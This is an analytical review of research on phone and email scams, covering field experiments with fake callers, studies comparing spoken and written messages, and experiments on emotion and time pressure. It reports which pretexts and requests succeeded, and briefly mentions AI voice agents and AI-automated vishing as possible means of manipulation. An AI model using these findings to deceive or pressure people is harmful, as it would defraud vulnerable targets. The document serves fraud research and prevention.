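In *A Study of Targeted Telephone Scams Involving Live Attackers*, Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson used human callers. They recruited undergraduates at the University of California, Irvine, offered each a $15 gift card, and told them that someone would try to deceive them by phone within three months. Of the 234 who joined, 48 never picked up. The remaining 186 had an average age of 19.

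The callers claimed to work for the registrar, the campus IT office or the parking service. They usually mentioned a problem, such as a hacked registration system or a virus on the student's computer, before asking for one piece of personal information. Combining three offices, three openings and three requests produced 27 scripts. The callers got the information in 58 of the 186 calls (31%), but their success depended heavily on what they asked for.

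| Information requested | Calls | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 44 | 33 (75%) |
| Postal address | 33 | 17 (52%) |
| Computer's IP address | 18 | 4 (22%) |
| Car licence plate | 16 | 3 (19%) |
| Social Security number | 58 | 1 (2%) |
| Driver's licence number | 17 | 0 |

Email and postal addresses account for 50 of the 58 successes, and students' email addresses were usually listed in the public campus directory. For the other four items, the callers succeeded in 8 of 109 calls, about 7%. The students evidently distinguished between harmless and risky requests even with a person waiting for their answer. They may have weighed each request or just followed a rule about never giving out a Social Security number.

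People may relax such rules for a caller they know. Tu et al. describe an earlier test by Aburrous et al. in which female coworkers phoned 50 employees and persuaded 32% to reveal their online banking usernames and passwords. These callers had the advantage of an existing relationship, which is separate from any advantage of speaking live.

The registrar story worked in 44% of calls, the IT story in 35% and the parking story in only 6%. These figures exaggerate the differences, because the parking callers never asked for an email or postal address. After Harris and colleagues adjusted for the information requested, the odds of success were still about three times as high for the registrar story as for the parking story, and about four times as high for the IT story. These estimates are rough, with a 95% interval for IT of 1.07 to 15.63. The parking story also had a weakness, since only 62%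 of the students who heard it owned a car or could use one. Stories worked better when they matched the listener's circumstances, as with the payroll calls in Arizona.

It is less clear which way of asking worked best. Harris and colleagues designed most of the openings either to frighten the students or to build rapport by asking for help, but they didn't report success rates for the openings or include them in their statistical model. They published the recordings with each call's script number and result, so another team could calculate the rates. In Tu and colleagues' experiment, threats and rewards had similar results, at 23 and 19 people out of 600.

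Harris and colleagues suggest that phone scams can work better than email scams because people in a live conversation feel pressure to respond quickly. Their experiment doesn't test this, as it had no emails or recorded calls for comparison. Their rules also kept callers from doing much of what a live caller can do. If a student's questions would have forced the caller to depart significantly from the script, the call counted as a failure, whereas a criminal would have made up an answer.

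Even within those limits, some students complied despite their doubts. One asked, "So what do you need my IP address for again?" and gave it later in the call. The reporter in Portugal also questioned the callers and still lost money.

The success rate was 30% for students called one to two months after the warning and 32% for those called after two to three months, a difference that chance could easily explain. Every student had received the warning, so this comparison can't show whether it had no effect or a lasting one. Bullée's phone experiment is better suited to that question because it compared trained employees with untrained ones.

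### An invented agency and 644 older adults

Yu and colleagues gave no warning to their 644 participants, whose average age was 85.6. The participants already belonged to a long-running study of ageing, so the researchers had results from tests of their memory and thinking, financial knowledge and awareness of scams. All were due to receive two letters from the invented agency and two attempted phone calls from a live agent. The 223 with an email address on file also received emails.

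The agents spoke to 203 people: 186 who answered a call and 17 who called the number in the letter and email. Yu and colleagues classed 106 of them as "converted", or 16.4% of the full sample. Another 97 expressed doubts and disclosed nothing, and the remaining 441 never spoke to an agent.

"Conversion" covered people who gave the last four digits of their Social Security number, people who confirmed that they had not changed their account details, and people who raised no doubts. Someone who truthfully told the agent "no, I didn't request that" could therefore count as converted. About 12% of the sample shared personal information, and close to 5% gave the four digits.

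The larger figure has stayed in use longer. In *Statement of Christine Kieffer*, Kieffer (2026), who heads the foundation that helped run the experiment, told a US Senate committee that the 16% suggests millions of older Americans are vulnerable to fraud. That may well be true, but the 5% is a better guide to how many would hand over something a criminal could use. The sample was also 92% white and averaged 16 years of education, so it is a weak basis for national estimates.

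Low awareness of scams had the clearest link with conversion. On a seven-point scale where a higher score means less awareness, converted participants averaged 2.55 and sceptical ones 2.25. The sceptical group also scored higher on financial literacy (80% against 73%) and had the highest average score for cognition. Of its members, 4% had dementia, compared with 14% of the converted group. When the researchers excluded everyone with dementia, the differences in cognition and financial literacy were no longer statistically significant, but converted participants still had the lowest scam awareness. Loneliness, income and general trust in others didn't differ significantly between the groups.

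This doesn't show that low awareness caused people to convert, since Yu and colleagues did not assign anyone to be more or less aware. They also did not measure how much thought anyone gave to the call.

### Why the phone looks nine times as effective as email

Yu and colleagues contacted people by phone and by email with the same story. Ninety-four people who answered a call converted, and eight who received an email clicked on its link.

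| | Phone | Email |
|---|---|---|
| People approached | 644 | 223 |
| People reached | 186 answered | 143 opened it |
| Counted as a response | 94 converted | 8 clicked |
| Rate per person approached | 94 ÷ 644 = 14.6% | 8 ÷ 223 = 3.6% |
| Rate per person reached | 94 ÷ 186 = 50.5% | 8 ÷ 143 = 5.6% |

The phone looks four times as effective as email per person approached and nine times as effective per person reached. Comparing 50.5% with 3.6% would suggest fourteen times, but this is misleading because the first figure excludes unanswered calls while the second includes unopened emails.

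None of these ratios measures the effect of the medium alone, partly because the outcomes differ. A person on the phone could count as converted just by raising no doubts, whereas a person reading the email had to click on something. Someone who believed the email but didn't click isn't among the eight. If we count only people who gave the four digits, the phone rate per person approached falls to about 5%, not far above the 3.6% who clicked. But giving those digits is a bigger step than clicking, so this comparison may understate the phone's effectiveness.

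The people reached by phone also differed from those reached by email. People who answer calls from unknown numbers may be more trusting, lonelier or at home more often than those who don't. Only about a third of the sample had an email address on file, and those people may have been more used to online scams. Yu and colleagues don't report how these 223 people responded to the calls. Those results would have allowed a comparison between more similar groups.

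The contacts also affected one another. The first letter went out on October 6, the calls began on October 11, and the first emails went out on October 19. A caller could therefore be following up a letter the person had already read, which might make the story more believable. By the time an email arrived, some recipients had dealt with the matter by phone and had no reason to click, while others had decided it was a scam.

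A rate per person reached can be misleading. Of the 17 people who phoned the agency themselves, 12 (71%) converted, compared with 50.5% of those who answered a call. The rate was probably higher because most people who doubted the message never phoned, not because people are more gullible when they can read a message and respond in their own time. The letters may also have had other successes that nobody could count. The agency's website received 246 visits, but the researchers could identify only 20 participants among the visitors because the rest had not entered their access codes.

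Rates per person approached can give a fair comparison if researchers assign people to each medium at random and count the same action. Rates per person reached can still mislead in such a trial, because the medium affects who is reached. Tu and colleagues did not report how many people picked up, so readers can calculate only the rate per person approached. If one in five had answered, the 10.3% for the best version would have been about half of those reached.

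With other participants and stories, email scams can succeed more often than phone scams. In *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques* (2026), 12 people said how they would respond to staged scams. The emails succeeded 48.3% of the time and the phone calls 6.6%, mostly because people distrusted the calls. Twelve people describing what they would do is very weak evidence, but it is a useful check on the assumption that phone scams always work better.

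A better trial would leave one group a voicemail and send another an email with the same wording and phone number, then count how many people in each group called that number. A third group, phoned by a person who read out the same message, would start to show what a live call adds.

### Deceiving people without taking their money

Asking people for consent before phoning them may make them suspicious, but researchers who don't ask are deceiving people without their agreement. The American Psychological Association's guidelines, as quoted in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, allow deception only if the study's value justifies it and no honest method would work. They forbid it if researchers expect it to cause severe emotional distress. They also require researchers to explain the deception as early as they can and let people withdraw their data. The article argues that these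 conditions are insufficient, because people who don't know about the deception can't decide whether to take part in a deceptive study.

Harris and colleagues largely met that objection by telling students in advance. Tu and colleagues did not ask for consent, and their recording revealed the study only to people who had entered a digit. People who hung up after hearing about an IRS lawsuit got no explanation during the call, but the university's IT help desk knew about the study and could reassure anyone who reported it. When complaints arrived, the ethics board reviewed the procedure and decided that the benefits outweighed the harm.

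Yu and colleagues planned to discuss the experiment with participants afterwards and give them a presentation on fraud. The pandemic disrupted this, and the discussions were still going on when the paper appeared in September 2023, almost two years after the calls. By contrast, in *Informing, simulating experience, or both*, researchers sent fake phishing emails to staff at a government ministry and explained the experiment to everyone the day after the last email. *When a Negative Experience Sticks With You* points out, though, that debriefing may repair harm but can't undo the deception.

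None of the phone experiments asked for money. A participant who sent some could suffer distress even if the researchers returned it immediately, and collecting private data is also risky. Tu and colleagues therefore recorded that someone had pressed a key but not which one. Harris and colleagues replaced personal details in their recordings with a tone, and posed only as campus officials because federal law prohibits impersonating government workers. Sharevski and colleagues dropped the request for Social Security digits, judging it too risky for blind participants who receive Social Security benefits.

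These precautions make the results harder to interpret. Tu and colleagues could not tell real digits from invented ones, and people may give out four digits more readily than nine. More importantly, the experiments end at about the point where a real scam becomes dangerous. Ethics boards would be unlikely to approve the hours of threats that the reporter in Portugal endured.

Yu and colleagues' agents avoided high-pressure tactics, and the researchers believe real fraudsters would have converted many more people. They may be right, but pressure can also alarm people into hanging up, and Carter found that skilled fraudsters try not to cause alarm. No field experiment has tested which effect is larger. None of the callers in these experiments talked over people's questions or forbade them to hang up.

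Laboratory studies can avoid some of these problems. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) recommends them where they are feasible, because participants can know they are in an experiment. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), for example, AI callers tried to get information from recruited volunteers in staged scenarios. Volunteers can also agree to a deadline or an upsetting film, so researchers can vary the pressure, though it is much milder than a criminal would apply.

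## Experiments comparing hearing with reading

People who hear a trick question fall for it more often than people who read it. *Listening Speaks to Our Intuition While Reading Promotes Analytic Thought* (Geipel and Keysar, 2022) reports this result from five experiments with 1,243 people, or 1,366 counting an extra group in the fourth. It is the most direct evidence that hearing words can, by itself, reduce deliberation. Participants sat at a computer and either listened to a recording or read the same words on the screen, then typed or clicked an answer on a new page. Neither group could return to the question from that page. The experiments did not include phone calls or attempts to get anything from the participants.

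### Five experiments with trick questions

The first experiment tested whether people notice false premises in trivia questions. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer two, although the Ark was Noah's. Each of the 89 participants heard 15 questions and read another 15, and a third of the questions contained an error like this. Participants had been warned that some questions might be wrong and told to press a "Wrong" button when they noticed one. They caught 53% of the false questions they read and 43% of those they heard. Scam calls can also include questions with false premises. In Yu and colleagues' calls, for example, the question about an account change relied on the premise that the agency was real.

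Three of the other experiments used riddles. In one riddle, you are running a race and overtake the runner in second place. What place are you in now? "First" comes to mind immediately because it is one place better than second, but you have only taken that runner's place, so the answer is second. Solving the riddle takes no special knowledge, only a moment to check the obvious answer.

In the last experiment, participants judged whether a conclusion followed logically from two statements. For example, all living things need water, and roses need water, so roses are living things. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because the first statement doesn't rule out non-living things that need water, such as steam engines. In all 12 arguments, logic and common knowledge pointed to opposite answers.

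| Task | People compared | Correct when read | Correct when heard | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia with a false premise | 89 | 53% | 43% | 0.32 |
| Riddles, Chicago laboratory | 353 | 35% | 25% | 0.40 |
| Riddles, online, whole text visible | 263 | 54% | 37% | 0.73 |
| Riddles, online, one phrase at a time | 239 | 47% | 37% | 0.43 |
| Judging arguments | 149 | 60% | 54% | 0.34 |

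The effect size d is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. At d = 0.4, a randomly chosen reader would outscore a randomly chosen listener roughly 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the medium made no difference. This advantage is modest, and reading was far from reliable protection. Readers in the Chicago laboratory still got about two-thirds of the riddles wrong.

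The remaining experiment, with 389 Mandarin speakers in Beijing, compared riddles with ordinary questions that had no tempting wrong answer. Listeners scored 26 percentage points lower on the riddles than on the ordinary ones, and readers scored 15 points lower. Some listeners had trouble hearing the recordings, but excluding everyone with missing answers barely changed the result. The effect is therefore not limited to English or to alphabetic writing.

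In the American experiments that included ordinary questions, listeners did about as well on them as readers. On the trivia, for example, listeners got 80% right and readers 81%. Geipel and Keysar take this as evidence that listeners had understood the words and were more inclined to accept the first answer that occurred to them. This is reasonable, but the ordinary questions were easy. One asked what Rudolph's nose did to help guide Santa's sleigh. Listening could make hard questions harder without visibly affecting answers to such easy ones.

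### Rereading and the reader's control of pace

The fourth experiment tested whether readers do better than listeners only because they can reread. Geipel and Keysar showed an extra group of readers each riddle one phrase at a time, with no way to go back. This group solved 47% of the riddles, compared with 37% for listeners and 54% for people who could see the whole text. Rereading therefore seems to account for a little under half of the 17-point gap between the last two groups.

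Some of the remaining gap could come from control over pace. The people who read one phrase at a time decided when to see the next one, so they could stop and think halfway through a riddle. The listeners heard the riddle at the speaker's speed and controlled only when to move on to the answer page. If this explains the remaining gap, the cause is the lack of control over pace rather than hearing itself, though a phone call has the same disadvantage.

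The experiment on judging arguments gave the two groups more equal control, because both clicked from one short statement to the next. Its gap was the smallest, at six percentage points, and was statistically significant on one test (p = 0.041) but not on another (p = 0.051). Listeners answered 54% correctly, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Because the experiment had no arguments in which logic and common knowledge agreed, it can't show whether listeners relied more on what they already believed or simply found the task harder.

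The trivia results also depended on the order of the tasks. Reading had an advantage only among people who did the listening half first. Geipel and Keysar suggest that reading first put the others in an analytic frame of mind that lasted into the listening half. But practice would produce the same pattern. If people get better at spotting false questions as they go along, practice would add to the advantage of reading for those who read second and offset the disadvantage of listening for those who listened second.

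Geipel and Keysar's explanation is that speech encourages intuition out of habit, because people learn to speak without formal teaching and use speech mostly in casual settings, whereas they learn to read at school and use writing for official business. It is unclear how far this habit would apply to a call about a lawsuit or a frozen bank account, since such a call doesn't seem casual.

In *Lay Rationalism in Speech and Writing*, a master's thesis that Keysar supervised, Rodriguez-Cruz (2023) showed readers text on timed slides so that they couldn't control the pace. The 400 participants made four choices between a sensible option and a more pleasant one, such as an expensive chocolate shaped like a realistic cockroach and a cheaper one shaped like a heart. They chose the sensible option 52% of the time after reading and 54% after listening, a difference that chance could easily explain.

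This might mean that the effect of medium disappears when readers can't set their own pace. But the experiment also used a different kind of question. Preferring time with friends to more money isn't a mistake, so people could still choose it after deliberating carefully. Listeners took about 30% longer to choose, but this may be because the recording also read out the questions, not because they deliberated more.

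### Unfamiliar proposals and missed details

Hearing a description can also make something new seem safer. *Language modality influences risk perception* (Geipel, Hadjichristidis and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments in which 984 people heard or read about the advantages and disadvantages of new technologies such as vaccine strips, then rated each technology's risks and benefits from 1 to 9. In the third experiment, listeners rated the risks lower than readers did (5.8 versus 6.4 on average) and the benefits higher (7.1 versus 6.7). The medium made no difference for familiar subjects such as nuclear energy and pesticides.

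Listeners also had more positive feelings about the new technologies, which seems to explain part of the effect. The researchers argue that people have settled feelings about familiar subjects but form an impression of unfamiliar ones on the spot. Moving money to a "safe account" is unfamiliar to most people, so it might seem less risky in a call than in an email. The shift was only about half a point, though, and the speakers used a neutral tone. A scam caller typically tries to make one risk seem enormous and another negligible, and these experiments didn't test that combination.

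People may not notice what they miss while listening. In *The Effect of Presentation Media on Recipient Performance in Text-based Information Systems*, Kasper and Morris gave 24 business faculty and graduate students messages by email, audio and video. The participants understood messages better when they read them than when they listened, but found no medium harder than the others. The result is tentative because the study had so few participants, but if it is right, listeners who miss something may feel they have followed everything and so not ask for a repeat.

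Wandering attention is a less certain explanation. Geipel and Keysar cite studies in which people's minds wandered more when they listened to stories than when they read them. *When there is noise on Sherlock Holmes* (2023) reports slightly more mind wandering among listeners, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Answering aloud may also matter. Everyone in Geipel and Keysar's experiments typed or clicked their answers, while someone on the phone has to speak. *Writing Increases Precision-Weighted Inference of Conceptual Organization* (2026) reports that university students' written responses scored higher than their spoken ones on a computerised measure of analytic thinking. The measure analyses language, so higher scores don't establish that the writers reasoned better. But if writing an answer does help people think, experiments with typed answers understate the disadvantage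 of being on the phone.

### A likeable voice with a weak argument

Persuasion research is a better guide than mistakes on riddles to whether people will do what a speaker wants. By the 1960s, researchers had found that people generally understood written messages better, yet spoken ones seemed to change more minds. The psychologist William McGuire inferred that listeners must be much more willing than readers to accept what they take in.

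Chaiken (1975), in *An information-processing analysis of the effects of communication modality on opinion change*, reviewed the earlier studies and found weaker evidence that speech is more persuasive than writing than others had claimed. In a Japanese experiment from 1965, for example, students who read a message moved significantly towards its position and students who heard it did not, although the difference between the groups was not significant.

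Chaiken then tested whether the most persuasive medium depends on how difficult the message is. Participants received an easy or difficult version of an argument on video, on audio or in print. The easy version changed opinions most on video, then on audio, and least in print. The difficult version changed opinions most in print and least on audio. A confident delivery made little difference.

Comprehension probably explains much of this, because a good argument can't persuade people who haven't followed it. In a 1976 experiment by Chaiken and Eagly, people understood a simple message equally well in all three media but understood a difficult one best in print (described in Stiff and Mongeau, 2016, *Characteristics of Persuasive Settings*).

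In 1983, Chaiken and Eagly varied how likeable the speaker was and found that a likeable speaker was more persuasive on video than in print, while an unlikeable one was more persuasive in print. Stiff and Mongeau describe similar results for trustworthiness. They explain that live and video presentations draw attention to the speaker, which helps only if the audience thinks well of that person.

It is less clear how much of this influence remains when people hear the speaker but can't see them. Stiff and Mongeau group audio with print in their account of the likeability experiment. But they also describe a 2008 study by Braverman in which personal testimonials were more persuasive on audio and factual information was more persuasive in print. Audio can convey the speaker's emotion, which suggests a voice alone has some of the same influence.

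Chaiken (1980) describes a shortcut much like the peripheral route, in which people accept a conclusion because of the speaker without necessarily accepting the arguments.

Voice should help a friendly caller who gives a poor reason for a simple request. The listener can follow the request easily, the friendliness counts for more than it would in an email, and the listener can't go back over the reason. An honest adviser explaining why one pension is better than another would probably do better in writing than by phone if the case depends on several figures, because a listener who forgets some of them loses part of the reason to agree.

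A complicated story may also help a scammer, however. Chaiken mentions research suggesting that distraction can make a message more persuasive by making it harder to criticise. A confusing account of a criminal case may similarly keep the listener from noticing gaps in the story. The caller can then ask for something simple, such as the codes on a gift card. This would combine the advantages of a difficult explanation and an easy request, although none of these experiments tested the combination.

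Stiff and Mongeau conclude that no medium is the most persuasive overall. A voice agent is therefore unlikely to have a fixed advantage over a chatbot. Any advantage probably depends on what the agent asks for, how good its reasons are, and whether people like the way it sounds.

### Hearing someone you disagree with

A voice also affects how intelligent and thoughtful the speaker seems. In *The Humanizing Voice*, Schroeder, Kardas and Epley (2017) recorded six people explaining strong opinions about abortion, the war in Afghanistan, or country and rap music. They had 297 other people watch, hear or read one of the explanations and rate the speaker from −3 to 3 on qualities such as rationality and self-restraint. Among people who disagreed with the speaker or were neutral, the average rating was 0.63 for audio and 0.06 for a transcript (d = 0.55). Ratings for video were not significantly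 higher than for audio, so on this measure a phone caller loses little by not being seen.

In a second experiment, 607 people judged supporters of American presidential candidates. Those who disagreed with the speaker reported being more persuaded by voice than by text (2.49 versus 2.10 on a scale from 0 to 6, d = 0.29). But two of the four questions behind this score were about how hard the speaker had thought and how rational the speaker's beliefs were, so the score partly measures the speaker's apparent thoughtfulness again. It also relies on people's own reports of whether their beliefs had changed.

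This effect can help people understand each other, as when someone hears a political opponent and realises that a thoughtful person can hold the opposing view. A fraudster may also sound reasonable, but that is no evidence that the story is true. The target may even feel less need to check the story because the caller seems to have thought it through.

The benefit depends partly on the kind of voice. In a fourth experiment, Schroeder and colleagues had text-to-speech software read some of the same explanations. On ratings related to rationality, the computer voices fell between human voices and transcripts and did not differ significantly from either. On ratings related to warmth and emotion, people who disagreed with the speaker gave the computer voices an average of −0.04, compared with 0.37 for human voices and 0.41 for transcripts. The software's flat voice made speakers seem colder than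 plain text did. A voice agent with more natural intonation might avoid this.

A natural voice can also lead people to think a human wrote a computer's words. Schroeder and Epley (2016), in *Mistaking Minds and Machines*, compared people who read a speech with people who heard an actor perform it. Listeners were more likely than readers to think a human had created the speech, whether the author was a person or a computer.

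Most of these speakers were only explaining an opinion, but a job candidate wants something from the listener. In *The Sound of Intellect* (Schroeder and Epley, 2015), professional recruiters and people playing the role of employers watched, heard or read candidates' pitches. They judged the candidates to be more intelligent and thoughtful when they could hear them, which made the candidates more appealing. These pitches are closer to a request by phone or email, though the candidates were honest and the evaluators lost nothing by agreeing to hire one.

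### Live conversations and survey interviews

A recording can't respond to the listener. In *Spoken disagreement is more constructive than written disagreement*, Bevis, Schroeder and Yeomans (2026) instead had pairs of people discuss a controversial topic with each other, randomly assigning each pair to speak or write. Across experiments with 1,576 people, those who spoke reported greater understanding than those who wrote, by 0.45 standard deviations among pairs who disagreed. Their opinions also moved slightly further towards their partner's.

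At one university, the researchers compared what people believed their partner thought with what the partner actually thought. People who had spoken with their partner were more accurate than those who had written. A spoken conversation may therefore change minds by helping people understand an opposing view, which is a legitimate form of influence.

People also choose different words when they speak. To separate wording from sound, Bevis and colleagues had 971 observers hear or read conversations that others had originally spoken or typed. Observers who heard the spoken conversations rated how well the two people understood each other 0.28 standard deviations higher than observers who read them. For typed conversations, hearing the words made no significant difference. Experiments in which a speaker reads prepared text aloud may therefore miss some of the effect of natural speech. Comparisons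 between real calls and real emails mix the effect of hearing with the effect of different wording.

One of these experiments also varied whether people conversed live or with delays between messages, which could have helped separate the effect of voice from the pressure to reply quickly. But the experiment was much too small. The researchers could have reliably detected a change in the effect of speaking due to the delay only if it had been about five times as large as the change they observed.

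When people expected disagreement, 84% said they would rather write than speak. Someone who answers a cold call doesn't have that choice, and may have to refuse a request out loud when they would rather have done it in writing.

Geipel and colleagues also cite survey studies from 1967, 2009 and 2015 in which people gave more socially desirable answers in voice interviews than in text ones. A wish to make a good impression could also make it harder to refuse a caller. But hiding an embarrassing habit from an interviewer would be less relevant to scams than agreeing with whatever the interviewer suggests or giving the first acceptable answer to finish sooner, because the last two resemble compliance without deliberation.

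Spoken questions don't always lead to worse answers. Chaiken describes a 1958 study of classroom tests in which students did equally well whether they read the questions or heard them. But the students could ask to hear a question up to three times, unlike someone whose caller talks over their questions.

None of these experiments put people's savings at risk. Someone who answers a riddle carelessly might be more careful about a bank transfer, or might be too frightened to think as clearly as in the laboratory. Most of the listeners heard a recording, and the live partners in Bevis and colleagues' experiments were not trying to deceive anyone. Experiments that compare audio of AI scams with transcripts, or shopping agents that speak with ones that type, are closer to the situations in which a voice agent might manipulate someone.

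## Experiments on time pressure and strong emotion

Scam callers try to make their targets hurried and emotional, but people in the listening experiments were under no time pressure and had little reason to feel upset. Researchers have tested time pressure and emotion separately, mostly with printed or on-screen material, so their experiments can't measure the effect of a voice. They can test whether pressure makes people worse at resisting a scam, an assumption in most accounts of phone fraud.

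### Excitement, anger and misleading advertisements

The survey by Williams and colleagues couldn't show whether the strong emotion that fraud victims reported had caused their losses. To find out, researchers have to create the emotion themselves. Kircanski, Notthoff and colleagues (2017) did this with a rigged computer game in *Emotional Arousal May Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older and Younger Adults*. They recruited 116 adults aged 65 to 85 and 115 aged 30 to 40, and randomly assigned them to an exciting, an infuriating or a calm version of the game.

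Players had to press a key while a star was on the screen to win money or avoid losing it. In the exciting version, they lost a fairly large sum, such as $5, early in each round and then won small amounts to the sound of applause or a cash register. In the infuriating version, they won the large sum first and then gradually lost it to the sound of boos and buzzers. The calm version had tiny stakes and no sounds. After each of eight rounds, players rated their mood and looked for 30 seconds at an advertisement that the FTC had classed as misleading. They then rated from 1 to 7 how much they believed one of its claims, and how likely they would be to buy the product if cost didn't matter.

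Many players did not feel the emotion the researchers intended, so the main analysis kept only 139 of the 231. These were the players whose excitement or anger rose by at least half a point, and those in the calm group who stayed calm. Among them, excitement raised the intention to buy by 0.49 points compared with the calm version, and anger raised it by 0.50, each give or take about 0.4 points. Older people in the calm group averaged a little under 3 out of 7, so emotion made people less reluctant to buy, but not keen.

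Belief in the advertisements rose by only 0.07 points with excitement and 0.23 with anger, and chance could easily explain both increases. People evidently didn't need to find a claim more credible to want the product more. Kircanski and colleagues suggest that arousal may make the product itself seem more attractive, but they didn't measure this. If they are right, teaching people to spot false claims would only partly protect them, because someone can doubt an offer and still be tempted by it.

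Dropping 40% of the participants weakens the experiment because it partly undoes the random assignment. People who get worked up over a computer game were kept in the excitement and anger groups but dropped from the calm group. If such people are also more easily tempted by advertisements, the groups would have differed even if the emotion had no effect. Kircanski and colleagues found no significant differences between the people they kept and those they dropped on the characteristics measured beforehand, but these did not include excitability. The effect was weaker when they included everyone. They take this as a sign that the emotion was responsible, but a difference in excitability would produce the same pattern.

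The experiment also leaves out fear, the emotion that a threat of arrest is most likely to cause. The researchers did not ask people what they felt, but losing money while hearing boos probably frustrates people more than it frightens them. In earlier work by Lerner and colleagues, which the paper cites, anger made people more optimistic about risks and fear made them less so. A frightened person might therefore be more careful with money. That may not help on a scam call, because the caller presents moving the money as the careful choice.

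### Whether emotion affects only older people

A 2016 summary of the same experiment, *Heightened Emotional States Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older Adults*, reported that excitement and anger increased the intention to buy among older adults but not younger ones. The FINRA Investor Education Foundation, which helped pay for the research, announced the result with AARP in FINRA's press release *Emotions Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older Adults*. They said the result suggested that heightened emotion had no effect on younger adults' susceptibility.

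The summary and the later paper analysed data from the same 139 people differently. For the summary, the researchers used only the first four rounds, when emotions were strongest, and tested each age group separately. The effect was statistically significant only in the older group. But this doesn't show that the effect differed between the groups, because two similar results can fall on either side of the significance threshold. For the paper, the researchers used all eight rounds and tested the difference between the age groups directly. The estimates below come from that analysis.

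| Rise in intention to buy, compared with the calm group | Older adults | Younger adults |
|---|---|---|
| Excitement | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Anger | 0.63 | 0.35 |

The younger adults' estimates are 0.12 and 0.28 points smaller, but chance could easily produce differences of that size. Each combination of age and emotion had only 20 to 24 people, so the experiment could have detected only a large age difference. It gives no good reason to think that younger people are immune, and it can't show that emotion affects both groups equally.

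Older adults reported a greater intention to buy in every version of the game, by about half a point. This gap was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for how quickly people processed information. The experiment also had no honest advertisements for comparison, so the older adults may simply have liked the products more. Research on age and fraud in general is also unclear. *The psychology of the internet fraud victimization of older adults* (Shang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 21 studies and found no consensus on how mental decline affects older people's risk, and *Spot the Scam* (2026) describes the evidence on whether they are more susceptible as mixed.

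### Deadlines written into the message

A deadline in a letter gives readers a reason to hurry but leaves them time to think. Someone with a week to claim a prize can spend an evening checking whether it exists.

Wood, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Call to claim your prize*, showed 211 American adults a prize letter based on 25 real ones that had deceived victims. Some versions gave a deadline for claiming the prize, while others urged the reader to claim it "as soon as possible". The researchers also varied whether the sender claimed to have the reader's details from well-known shops such as Target and Walmart or from an unnamed vendor. Neither change had a detectable effect on how likely people said they were to call the number. The researchers had expected 5% to 10% of people to be willing to call, but 49% said they were at least somewhat likely to.

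This was a mild test of urgency because both versions told people to hurry. A letter that didn't mention time would have made a better comparison. In slides from a later talk, Wood (2024) reports another null result from comparing emotional "hot" letters with plainer "cold" ones. A follow-up experiment found differences in people's willingness to send money, but its letters also varied in the size of the prize and the fee. Asking for a fee made people less willing to respond in the 2018 study, so the fee seems to have mattered more to these readers than the deadline.

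The results for phishing emails are mixed. Sommestad and Karlzén, in *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing susceptibility*, combined 48 papers in which researchers sent fake phishing emails to people who weren't expecting them. On average, 21% of recipients did what the email asked. Established deceptive tactics made a difference overall, but this finding covers a range of tactics, not only deadlines. In one experiment they describe, an email that stressed scarcity and demanded swift action fooled almost as many people as a friendly, humorous one (9.1% against 10.3%). In another, the story made a much larger difference, with a credit card scam deceiving 0.3% of recipients and one about course registration deceiving 37%.

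Other researchers have found that urgency makes people more likely to respond to fraudulent messages. In an experiment cited by a later paper on time pressure, Wang and colleagues found that time limits had this effect on college students. Raywood Burke, in *Maladaptive Behaviour in Phishing Susceptibility*, cites a 2020 study by De Bona and Paci in which urgency drew more responses than authority, but also notes conflicting findings on scarcity.

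One reason for the disagreement may be that urgency prompts some readers to act and deters others. *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024) reports interviews with 25 people about scam text messages. Of the eight who mentioned urgency, two said it made them more likely to click, because they wanted to fix the problem immediately, and six said it made them less likely to. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a study of phishing emails written by AI, 52.4% of readers' comments about urgency were positive and 47.6% were negative. One reader thought a 48-hour deadline made the email more realistic, while another asked, "Why must this be urgent? why the pressure?"

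These are people's own explanations, and someone who says pressure makes them suspicious may still give in to it. But if a deadline does make some readers hurry and others suspicious, an experiment can find no average effect even though the deadline changed many people's decisions. The deadline would still help a criminal who sends millions of emails and needs only the readers who hurry.

Studies of real scams can make urgency look more powerful than it is. *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams* (2026) reports that payments were concentrated in encounters where the scammer applied time pressure (p = 0.005). But the sample was small, and scammers may apply pressure only when they ask for money. People who dropped out earlier would then never have faced it, so the same pattern would appear even if the pressure persuaded nobody.

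### Real limits on thinking time

Researchers can also create time pressure by limiting how long people have to decide. Jones, Towse and colleagues (2019), in *Email fraud*, asked 224 students and staff at a British university to judge 36 emails, half of them phishing. They told some participants they had five minutes for the whole task, or about eight seconds per email. The others worked at their own pace and took around 10 to 15 minutes.

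The mix of real and fake emails is important because a hurried person might catch every scam by calling every email fake. In an earlier experiment by Yan and Gozu, people told to read carefully identified more fraudulent emails than people told to answer at first glance. But every email was fraudulent, so the careful readers may have been better at telling real from fake, or only more suspicious. Jones, Towse and colleagues avoided this problem with a score called d′ ("d-prime"), which compares how often people flag phishing emails with how often they wrongly flag genuine ones. A score of zero means someone can't tell phishing emails from genuine ones.

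The average score was 1.00 with the time limit and 1.19 without it. These scores correspond to about 69% and 72% correct for someone who favours neither answer, so cutting people's thinking time by at least half lowered their accuracy by about three percentage points. The standardised effect (d = 0.32) is about the same size as the difference between hearing and reading false trivia questions in Geipel and Keysar's first experiment.

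A Chinese experiment found a somewhat larger effect. Lyu, Gao and Zhang (2025), in *The impact of time pressure and type of fraud on susceptibility*, had 170 people judge 16 written scenarios, half of them fraudulent. Some offered a gain, such as an unexpected prize, and others threatened a loss. People with a time limit were worse at telling real from fake overall (d′ of 1.70 against 2.49, apparently summed over the two kinds of scenario). The drop was significant for scenarios that threatened a loss, but not for those that offered a gain.

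Lyu and colleagues suggest that an offer of easy money is such a strong sign of fraud that people recognise it even in a hurry, while a plausible threat takes longer to see through. If so, time pressure should help a caller who says a bank account is in danger more than one who announces a lottery win. However, the result needs repeating, because each participant saw only four fraudulent scenarios of each kind and the paper describes the rating scale in two contradictory ways.

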